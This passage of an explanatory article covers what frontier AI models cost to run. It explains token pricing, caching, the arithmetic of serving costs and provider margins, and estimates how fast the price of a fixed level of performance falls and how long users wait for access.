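# What frontier AI models cost to run, and who can use a new one first

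## How AI models are priced and who sells access to them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models that exist at a given date. Companies that build large models and charge people to use them include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. A new frontier model is usually expensive to run at first. Within months or a few years, other models match its performance at a small fraction of the cost, though by then the newest level of performance may cost even more. Until then, some users have the new capability while others go without because they cannot afford it or nobody will sell it to them.

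To train a model, a developer feeds it huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference each time the model answers a request. Customers buy inference, though the price they pay also has to help recover the cost of training.

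### Paying by the token

Most providers charge for inference by the token, a short piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives a word, a number and a punctuation mark as examples. Providers post prices per million tokens, with a higher rate for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text a customer sends). For their current models, OpenAI and Anthropic charge five times as much for output as for input, and DeepSeek charges three times as much.

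Cached input has its own, much lower rate. A model working through a long conversation or a programming job receives the whole history again at every step. If the provider has stored the results of processing that text the first time, it can skip most of the work the second time, and it passes on part of the saving. OpenAI, in its rate card for large businesses, adds the parts up like this:

cost = (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

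The prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and DeepSeek's price list. Those for Moonshot's Kimi model come from *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a comparison by the billing-software company Solvimon.

| Model | Developer | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
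| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (off-peak) | DeepSeek | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (short prompts) | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

*US dollars per million tokens, late 2026.*

Anthropic's most expensive tokens cost 80 times as much as its cheapest. Anthropic gives the example of an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The input costs $0.20, the output $0.30, and the hour of running time $0.08, for a total of $0.58. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total drops to $0.428.

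The price of a token from a given model can also depend on how soon the customer wants it. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, and doubles them for a fast mode on some models. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its quickest service on GPT-6.2 Astra, and will charge six times from March 2027. DeepSeek doubles its rates during busy hours on weekdays. Very large customers may pay less than any of these rates, since Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case.

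Subscribers instead pay a flat fee for an allowance of use, and requests within that allowance cost nothing extra. OpenAI limits use by the week and by five-hour window, and fast mode uses up the allowance at 2.5 times the normal rate. A subscriber may therefore have access to a frontier model for a modest monthly fee but be unable to use it heavily all week.

### From the price of a token to the price of a task

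The posted price is what a provider publicly charges per million tokens. The serving cost is what the provider spends to produce those tokens, mainly on chips and electricity. The difference is the provider's margin, which can be negative. Providers seldom publish their serving costs, so outsiders have to estimate them. Users care about the cost per task, which is the number of tokens a task takes multiplied by their prices.

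It is hard to predict how many tokens a reasoning model will use. Developers train these models to write out long intermediate working before they answer, which improves results on difficult problems. With OpenAI's models, the customer never sees the raw working but pays for it at the output rate. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, one request can generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these hidden tokens. The guide's sample response contains 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the visible answer accounts for about a seventh of the output charge. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models on standard tests.

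Customers can usually choose how much reasoning a model does through an effort setting. A higher setting raises the bill without changing the posted price. To measure the effect, Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, had Moonshot's Kimi K3 try to fix five real software bugs across 2,700 runs. A typical run cost $0.117 at low effort and $0.561 at maximum effort, nearly five times as much. Costs also rose by 29.7% on average when Smékal replaced a full description of the bug with a bare statement of what the user wanted. The experiment shows that bills can vary widely at the same posted price, but it is a poor guide to how much extra effort improves results on harder work, because it covered only five bugs and the model fixed four of them in at least 98% of runs.

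The same runs show why a cost estimate needs separate rates for input, output and cached tokens. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens that Kimi K3 processed but 51.1% of the cost. The model had already seen 96.3% of the input, which came from the cache at a tenth of the normal price. Multiplying total tokens by the normal input price would therefore give a total that is far off.

A price list is an unreliable guide to which model is cheaper to use. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that in roughly a third of 336 comparisons, the model with the lower listed prices cost more to use. Token counts for the same text also vary between models. Anthropic's newer models divide text more finely than its older ones and count about 30% more tokens for the same passage, so an unchanged price per token would mean a higher price per page. In November 2026, Anthropic and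 OpenAI both released new top models, each priced at $8 and $40 per million tokens, down from $10 and $50 for their predecessors. Those prices are 20% lower, but whether a given job became 20% cheaper depends on how many tokens the new models use for it.

### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model is available only through its developer or partners the developer chooses. Customers can use Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's subscriptions and developer platform, or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

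The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (the "weights") as files that anyone can download. Anyone with enough suitable hardware can then run the model and charge others to use it. DeepSeek, for example, released DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 under the very permissive MIT licence (Willison, 2026). The download is 865 gigabytes, which is too large for an ordinary computer but not for a hosting company. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to competing hosts, and by November its page *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423* listed 12 companies selling the model. Their prices ranged from $0.90 to $1.95 per million input tokens and from $1.50 to $3.90 per million output tokens.

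Those hosts all offer the same model, and customers can switch between them very easily, so none can charge much more than the others for long. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore expect open-weight prices to sit close to the cost of the hardware needed to run the model. This makes open-weight prices the best public clue to serving costs in general, though a rough one. Two of the hosts were advertising 45% discounts, and the spread in prices does not simply reflect better service, since the host with the lowest posted price was also the fastest.

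Caching also makes posted prices harder to compare. The host that posted $0.90 for input carried about 41% of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, but its customers paid an average of $0.336 for input because 86.8% of it came from the cache. Four hosts with higher posted input prices had lower average input prices than this host.

Who can sell access to a model depends on its licence as well as on hardware. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 through its own service only and published the weights on July 27. The licence, posted with the weights on Hugging Face, the main public library of model files, allows anyone to run the model for their own purposes free of charge. But a business that sells access to models must first reach an agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls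 that threshold comically low, since almost every cloud company that resells models is already over it. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026) counted seven hosts offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices of $3 and $15. The reason they matched is not public, but it is what one would expect if Moonshot has a say in who resells the model. Others can run an open-weight model, but how far competition lowers its price is partly up to the developer.

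### Two prices that move in opposite directions

People who follow AI often hear that it is getting both much cheaper and much more expensive. Both claims can be true in the same year because they concern different quantities.

The fixed-performance price is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a chosen score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks. The score stays the same over time while the model can change, so the price might be today's cost of matching last year's best result. The frontier cost is the cost per task of whichever model performs best at a given date, so the score rises as models improve. Gundlach and colleagues found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the fixed-performance price fell roughly five- to tenfold a year, while the frontier cost rose between three- and eighteenfold a year.

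They explain how this can happen with simple arithmetic. Suppose inference becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it. A buyer who wants this year's record score then pays ten times what last year's record cost at the time, even though matching last year's record now costs only a tenth of what it did.

### How long a user has to wait

How long a user waits for a new capability depends on its initial cost at the frontier and how quickly the price of that level of performance falls each year.

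Let P be the cost per task when the capability first goes on sale, B the most that a given user will pay for the task, and f the factor by which the price of that level of performance falls each year. After t years the task costs P divided by f to the power t. The user gets access when that figure equals B, and solving for t gives the access delay:

t = ln(P/B) / ln(f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If B is already as large as P, there is no wait.

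In an invented example, a new model can do a task for $1,000, and a user has $1 to spend on it. If the price of the task falls 13-fold a year, the user can afford it after about 2.7 years. If it falls 5-fold a year, the wait is about 4.3 years. The wait depends on the logarithm of the ratio between price and budget, so large differences in budget make fairly modest differences in time. A user with ten times the budget gets access about 11 months sooner at the faster rate and 17 months sooner at the slower one. Rising frontier costs lengthen the wait. If the cost of the newest level of capability triples every year while the price of existing capabilities falls 5-fold, each year's new capability takes about eight months longer to reach a given budget than the previous year's did.

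The formula assumes that f stays constant, which it may not. If the price in the example fell 13-fold in the first year and 5-fold each year after that, the wait would be about 3.7 years. The formula also assumes that the model is on sale. A developer may use a new model internally for months, or sell it only to approved customers, and during that time nobody else can buy access, whatever their budget. For example, OpenAI's price list includes a cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, at $20 and $100 per million tokens, but only approved customers can buy it. Any time before general sale adds to the delay, unless a rival starts selling an equally capable model first.

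Forecasters care about the delay because it puts a rough bound on how long a few organisations keep the advantage of a useful new capability, or how long everyone else has to prepare for a dangerous one before it becomes common. Gundlach and colleagues note that many consumers can currently use the best models available, but warn that access may concentrate among high-budget users if frontier costs keep rising. The bound applies only to routine use, because someone who needs the $1,000 task done just once, whether to design a drug or to break into a bank, may well be able to pay for it on the first day.

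## Why a new model is expensive to serve, and what makes it cheaper

The main expense in running a model is buying or renting AI chips, which cost about the same per hour whether they produce many tokens or few. The serving cost per token is therefore roughly the chips' hourly cost divided by the number of tokens they produce in an hour.

Suppose a provider rents eight chips at $3 an hour each, and together they produce 2,000 tokens a second across all users. The provider pays $24 an hour for 7.2 million tokens, or about $3.33 per million. If the same chips produced 20,000 tokens a second, the cost would fall to about $0.33 per million. If they produced 2,000 tokens a second but customers kept them busy for only six hours a day, the cost would rise to about $13.33 per million, because the provider would still pay for the other eighteen hours.

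### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt together. In the second, called decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

During decoding, moving data often takes longer than calculating with it. The parts of a chip that do arithmetic can hold very little data, so the model's parameters, or weights, sit in separate memory beside them. The chips have to read the weights from that memory again for every token they produce. The research group Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), calculated how long this takes for Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them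 once takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 readings.

The chips also have to read stored data about the conversation so far. During prefill, the model computes numbers called keys and values for each token of the prompt, which it uses to write later tokens. The provider keeps these numbers in memory as the KV cache, so the chips don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. In Epoch AI's example, an 8,000-token prompt has a KV cache of about 280 megabytes, and the chips read all of it for each token they write.

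Every user needs the same weights, so a provider can read them once and use them for hundreds of users at the same moment. This is called batching. If B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, Epoch AI's figures give the time the rack needs to serve them all:

time in milliseconds = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

The 869 is the time spent reading the weights, which all users share. The 0.5B is the time spent reading their separate KV caches, and the 1.5B is the time spent on arithmetic. The rack can calculate and read memory simultaneously, so the total time depends on the slower of the two. Providers use both capacities at once by processing some users' prompts while the rack reads memory for other users' answers. Without this overlap, a batch of 870 users would take about two thirds longer.

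At $3 per chip per hour, the formula gives these costs:

| Users in the batch | Time to serve them all | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | $0.55 |
| 300 | 1.02 seconds | 294,000 | $0.20 |
| 870 | 1.31 seconds | 667,000 | $0.09 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 seconds | 667,000 | $0.09 |

Serving 870 users at once instead of 100 cuts the cost per token by a factor of six. Beyond 870, the speed of the arithmetic becomes the limit, and extra users only make everyone wait longer. An unpopular model has small batches, so it is expensive to serve even while people are using it.

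Real racks perform worse than the table suggests. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of a near-identical model. The calculations fit best when they assumed that the chips reached 65% of their rated speed in arithmetic and 30% in reading memory, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lowered Epoch AI's estimate for a full rack by more than a third.

Long prompts raise the cost much further. At the same $3 an hour, Epoch AI's corrected estimates imply that a million output tokens cost about $0.14 with 8,000-token prompts, $0.47 with 25,000-token prompts and $5.70 with 128,000-token prompts. The longest prompts are 16 times the length of the shortest, but their output costs about 40 times as much. These figures include the cost of reading the prompt and assume that none of it is already in the cache. A programmer whose AI agent is working through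 a large codebase may pay the same posted price for output as someone who asks a short question, even though the programmer's tokens cost far more to produce.

### Faster answers cost more

A provider can produce each user's tokens faster by splitting the model across more chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to read. But the chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange has a fixed delay, however little data it carries. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off in detail. With its figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, each exchange takes at least 11 microseconds. A model with 80 layers and four exchanges per layer therefore spends about 3.5 milliseconds per token on exchanges, which limits it to about 290 tokens a second for each user, no matter how many chips the provider adds. Techniques that produce several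 tokens per pass can raise that limit.

Fast service also requires smaller batches, which use the chips less efficiently. Erdil estimated the cost of serving Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on H100s rented at $2 an hour. If the chips did arithmetic at full capacity, a million tokens would cost $0.11. The cost rises to $0.70 at 83 tokens a second per user, which Erdil's model gives as a good compromise for customers who value speed highly. The surcharges that Anthropic and OpenAI add for their fast modes are consistent with this, although the companies do not publish how much of the surcharge covers the extra cost of serving.

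The same model helps explain why output costs more than input. Chips can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, and Erdil expects this to use at least half of their capacity, compared with about 17% when they write an answer. On that basis, output should cost about three times as much as input. On current price lists, it costs three to five times as much.

### Smaller models and distillation

The chips perform about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses, so a model half the size needs half the arithmetic, and the chips have half as many weights to read. A small model can match a larger one if its developer trains it on more text. That makes training more expensive, but the developer saves money on every token it serves afterwards.

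As a hypothetical example, a developer could train a large model on 10 trillion tokens, or get the same performance by training a model half the size on 40 trillion. The smaller model takes twice as much arithmetic to train but half as much to run. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the same model on one, so the savings from running the smaller model equal the extra training arithmetic after about 60 trillion tokens. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used that many in a month, though cached input, which needs little arithmetic, probably made up much of the total. If a model is popular, making it smaller and training it for longer therefore soon reduces the total arithmetic.

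Distillation is another way to get a good small model. The developer has a large model answer many questions, then trains a small model to imitate the answers. The small model can learn more from a worked solution than from the same amount of ordinary text, but it may do badly on tasks the examples did not cover.

Small models can also store fewer facts. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compared models by the expected cost of a correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. A model that costs one cent per attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs ten cents per correct answer. On this measure, small models were cheapest for basic quantitative problems, and large models were cheapest for questions that required a lot of knowledge.

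The savings from longer training or distillation are hard to quantify at the frontier because developers often use both on the same model and rarely publish the sizes or training data of their closed models. The 80-fold price gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 does not measure these savings, because the two models do not perform equally well and Anthropic may earn different margins on them.

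### Using part of the model for each token

In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters belong to groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic about 30-fold.

The saving in memory traffic is smaller, because different users' tokens need different experts. Take a model that uses one expert in 32. To generate one token for each user, the chips read about 3% of the expert weights with one user, about 64% with 32 users and about 96% with 100. The provider also has to keep all the experts in memory, even those not in use, which makes the largest models awkward to host. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a set of hardware tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 do not fit on a single server of Nvidia's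 B200 chips.

Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, costs $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens a second. He estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, costs $1.31 at 61 tokens a second. DeepSeek-V3 is slightly cheaper and almost twice as fast, even though it has more parameters. A mixture-of-experts model usually performs worse than a conventional model with the same total number of parameters, but much better than a conventional model with only as many parameters as it uses per token.

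### Lower numerical precision

Developers have traditionally stored each weight as a 16-bit number. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits means the chips have less data to read, and newer chips can also do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil estimated a cost of $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit weights, $0.37 with 8-bit weights and $0.23 with 4-bit weights. Speed also rose, from 83 to 122 tokens a second.

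However, rounding introduces small errors, and Erdil's estimates do not cover their effect on the model's answers. The loss in quality is usually slight at 8 bits but can be noticeable at 4. A developer can reduce it by rounding the weights during training so that the model adapts. Two hosts selling the same open-weight model may round it differently, and the cheaper one may give worse answers. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a benchmark of AI hardware, includes accuracy checks so that a system cannot score higher by degrading the model.

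### Speculative decoding

A large model takes almost as long to write one token as to check several, because in both cases the chips spend most of the time reading weights. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own, and the process repeats.

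The acceptance rule preserves quality exactly. If the small model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the large model accepts it with probability p/q, or always if p is at least as large as q. With a suitable correction after each rejection, the tokens follow the same probabilities as if the large model had written them alone. The gain depends on how often the large model accepts a draft. In Erdil's formula, if it accepts each token with probability α and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, each pass yields on average

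(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

tokens. With an acceptance rate of 80% and five drafted tokens, that is about 3.4 tokens per pass.

Erdil found that at a given cost per token, speculative decoding raised the speed of Llama 3 70B by 66% and doubled that of Llama 3.1 405B. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that the best versions triple decoding speed. Prompts take as long to read as before, so the provider's total output rises only by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The benefit shrinks with very large batches, because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the chips have no spare capacity to check drafts.

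### Reusing the cache

Providers can offer a discount on cached input because they keep the KV cache between requests and process only the new text. This doesn't affect quality because the stored numbers are the same ones the model would compute again. In Epoch AI's example with 8,000-token prompts, processing the prompts takes two thirds of the arithmetic, so if 90% of each prompt were already cached, the total arithmetic would fall by about 60%.

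To measure how well this works in practice, Quilici and colleagues recorded 393 coding sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and replayed their pattern of requests on various chips. A server of Nvidia B300 chips running 384 sessions at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro had 91% of the input in its fastest memory and another 1.4% in slower memory. A server of B200 chips, which have less memory, handled 196 sessions and had 73% in fast memory and nearly 20% in slow memory.

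The provider also has to send each request to the chips that hold the right cache. In one test with another model, a setup that often sent requests to the wrong chips reused only 28.8% of the input, although 96% was theoretically reusable.

Developers can also design models with smaller caches. Erdil calculated that, with 100,000 tokens of context, Mistral Large 2 has to read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token it writes. At $2 per chip per hour, these reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed cache about a sixth of the size, but this requires more arithmetic.

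### New chips and better software

Newer chips read memory and calculate faster, but they also cost more, so the important measure is how many tokens they produce per dollar. Estimates of the improvement vary widely. Erdil compared three generations of Nvidia chips up to the H100 and found that each new one ran about 25% faster at the same cost per token. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 delivered 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100 on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

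The two results differ at least partly because the studies tested different conditions. Erdil modelled short prompts and estimated how much faster tokens would arrive at the same cost. Quilici and colleagues tested long coding sessions, where the B300's larger memory helps a lot, and ran the B300 with 4-bit numbers. Their 12-fold gain therefore includes savings from both the new chip and lower precision. Multiplying it by Erdil's savings from 4-bit weights would count some savings twice. Multiplying the savings from all the techniques would also overstate the total, because several of them relieve the same memory bottleneck.

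Chip prices also limit how much of the improvement reaches customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, high-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024.

A model is most expensive to run when it is new, in large part because engineers have to write and tune code for each combination of model and chip. When Kimi K3 came out, the widely used serving program vLLM could not combine speculative decoding with the method needed to spread the model over several B200 servers. Quilici and colleagues found performance on those chips very poor until engineers fixed the problem. On AMD's competing MI355X chip, vLLM was unusable for long coding sessions in the first week. Artificial Analysis also saw engineers improve the setups for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a "near-daily basis" after its release. A provider that waits a few months can therefore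 run the same model on the same chips at a lower cost per token.

### What providers earn on inference

These techniques reduce the serving cost, but the price also depends on the provider's margin. The gross margin on inference is the share of revenue left after subtracting the serving cost. If the serving cost is $15 and the price is $100, the gross margin is 85%.

Anthropic disclosed much more about its costs in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and less than a third of that is estimated to have gone on serving customers. Revenue for the same period was $16.3 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 compute plans are 'highly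 uncertain', analyst says*. These figures imply that serving customers took less than about 18% of revenue, leaving a gross margin of at least about 82% if computing is the only cost counted.

Other figures for Anthropic are similar. The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives 85%, which fits if it refers to serving costs alone. Sina's *Anthropic单季营收115亿美元利润转正，毛利率超70%靠什么实现？* (2026), a second-hand report, says the margin on inference rose from 38% to above 70%. These figures suggest that Anthropic keeps well over half of what customers pay for inference, and perhaps more than four fifths.

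*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. That spending includes training and research, so the rise does not mean that Anthropic's gross margin on inference fell to 42%. About half of the quarter's $9.9 billion bill went on short-term contracts, which cost Anthropic significantly more than comparable long-term ones. A token produced on chips under such contracts costs more, so serving costs can rise even if the model and the software have not changed.

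Much less is known about other developers. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models, and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost.

### Whether falling prices reflect subsidy

OpenAI's total loss in 2025 does not show whether it sells inference below cost. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion that year, according to reported figures cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Some critics argue that AI is cheap only because investors are paying for it, and that prices will rise when they stop. OpenAI's accounts are the best evidence for this view, but a company can make a profit on every token and still lose money overall if it spends more than that profit on developing the next model.

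Anthropic, at least, seems to sell inference for far more than it costs to serve. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) attributes part of that to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. These figures combine all customers, so they could hide products that lose money. A subscriber who uses the full allowance every week may well cost more to serve than the monthly fee.

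The prices of competing hosts of open-weight models provide a second test, since these hosts have no training costs to recover and little reason to sell at a loss for long. Erdil looked at the fastest host running Llama 3 on Nvidia chips in 2024, which charged $0.20 per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version and $0.90 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Both prices appeared to be higher than the cost of renting the chips, but less than twice as high. Some of the discounted prices advertised today may be below cost, but most prices in the market probably are not.

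Subsidy is also a poor explanation for prices that keep falling year after year. If a provider started out selling at cost and cut its prices tenfold each year while its costs stayed the same, after two years it would be charging one cent for every dollar it spent. Hardware tests, which do not depend on pricing, show that a given amount of equipment now produces far more tokens than it used to.

Changes in margin can still distort the price record over shorter periods. A developer that cut its gross margin from 85% to 50% when a rival appeared would lower its price by 70% without any improvement in technology. Conversely, if a provider has been charging half of what a model costs to serve, ending the subsidy would double the price. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the price would return to its old level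 within four or five months.

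## How fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls

To track the price of a fixed level of performance, researchers pick a benchmark score, such as 75% on a science exam, and list the models that reach it. They multiply the number of tokens each model uses per question by the price per token, and take the lowest total at each date. This total falls when a developer releases a cheaper model that reaches the score, or when a provider cuts the price of an existing one. It therefore reflects all the savings described in the previous section, plus any change in providers' margins.

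### Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, applied this method for Epoch AI to five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the price of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, which is about a 13-fold fall each year.

The price fell faster for some skills than for others. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same study, it fell 50–52% a quarter for mathematics and 39–43% for game-based puzzles. That is 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for puzzles. At those rates, the fastest-falling mathematics price would be down about 350-fold after two years, and the slowest-falling puzzle price about 50-fold.

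Roodman and Bye's main example comes from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. An OpenAI model released on January 31, 2025 could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop.

The paper calls the first model o3, but OpenAI released o3-mini that day and o3 in April 2025. The date suggests o3-mini, though the cost fits o3 better. At o3-mini's launch price of $4.40 per million output tokens, 30 cents would pay for about 68,000 tokens per question, which is a lot for this exam. At o3's launch price of $40, it would pay for 7,500. If the model was o3, the 725-fold fall took about 15 months. Either way, the price fell at least 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

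Roodman and Bye also compare AI with earlier technologies and find that its price has fallen 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, measured as a ratio of logarithmic rates. Batteries took 33 years, from 1991 to 2024, to become about 100 times cheaper. At 13-fold a year, the price of AI falls that much in about 1.8 years. The record for AI is much shorter than the one for batteries. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the AI data start in 2023 and that the earlier figures are extrapolations.

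The average also includes long periods when costs barely fall. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Someone who expected a steady 13-fold decline starting in 2025 would have waited about a year for a large drop.

### The fall slows as a capability ages

The price of a given score falls fastest just after models first reach it. Roodman and Bye estimate that it initially falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and that two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

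They suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Engineers also have the most left to improve when a model is new, as the early trouble with Kimi K3 showed. Another likely reason is that developers usually build record-setting models to be as good as possible, with cost secondary, and smaller models that do the same job follow.

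Roodman and Bye give only the rates at the start and after two years, so any path between them is an interpolation. The simplest assumption is that the logarithmic rate falls evenly from one to the other. After t years, for t up to two, the price has then fallen by a factor of

exp(4.315t − 0.693t²)

where exp is the exponential function. This gives a 37-fold fall in the first year and a 9-fold fall in the second, or about 350-fold in total. A constant 13-fold rate would give 169-fold.

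How long people wait for access depends on how the rate of price decline changes over time, as well as on the average rate. The table compares waiting times under the two assumptions. In the slowing case, the price falls 4.7-fold a year from the third year on.

| Required fall in price | Wait if the decline slows | Wait at a constant 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7 months | 11 months |
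| 100-fold | 16 months | 22 months |
| 1,000-fold | 32 months | 32 months |
| 10,000-fold | 50 months | 43 months |

If a task costs $1,000 at launch, a company that can pay $100 gets access four months sooner than the constant rate implies, while someone who can pay only 10 cents waits seven months longer. The slowdown helps users who can almost afford a new capability and hurts those who need it to become extremely cheap. The last row is the least certain because it assumes the two-year rate continues for another two years.

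### A regression on benchmark costs

Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated the five- to tenfold yearly fall mentioned earlier, used a different statistical approach. They recovered Artificial Analysis price pages from April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and took the lowest price any provider charged for each model. They then multiplied these prices by Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of practice papers for the AIME (an American mathematics competition), and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs.

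When a model's price changed, the paper counted the new price as a separate data point. It had 138 points from 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 points from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified. It left out prices of zero, which were probably promotions, and price rises caused by cheap hosts dropping an old model.

Their main analysis keeps only the best-value models. It drops any model if an earlier one had already scored higher at a lower cost. To the models that remain, they fitted the equation

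log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

where logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near the top, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for almost twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. This makes sense because the last few points on a benchmark usually take much more computing than the middle ones. The coefficient β₁ captures how much more a higher score costs at a given date, and β₂ captures how the cost of the same score changes over time. With natural logarithms and time in years, the price falls each year by a factor of exp(−β₂).

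The results, as yearly factors with 90% confidence intervals in brackets, were:

| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) |
| AIME practice papers | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |

Prices clearly fell for science and mathematics, though the intervals are wide. For software engineering, the closest of the three to paid work, the data are also consistent with no change or a rise (a factor below 1).

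These estimates are closer to Epoch AI's 13-fold than they look. Thirteen is well inside the interval for the AIME papers and just outside the one for GPQA Diamond. Roodman's data also run into mid-2026, when some prices fell very quickly, while Gundlach and colleagues' data end in November 2025.

Gundlach and colleagues also ran the regression separately for models in different score ranges. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Models reached the low scores first, so this fits Roodman and Bye's finding that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as time passes. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that methods such as distillation and mixture of experts may also have lowered prices most for the more capable models.

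### Hardware, competition and better methods

Gundlach and colleagues investigated why prices fell by comparing the rate of decline across all models with the rate for open-weight models. Hosts of an open-weight model already compete with one another, so they have little profit margin left to cut. If prices fall faster overall than for open-weight models, the difference may be due to growing competition.

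For hardware, they used an estimate that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year. That alone makes inference about 1.43 times cheaper annually. Dividing the open-weight trend by this figure leaves what they call algorithmic progress. They define it broadly, so it includes distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. The factors multiply like this:

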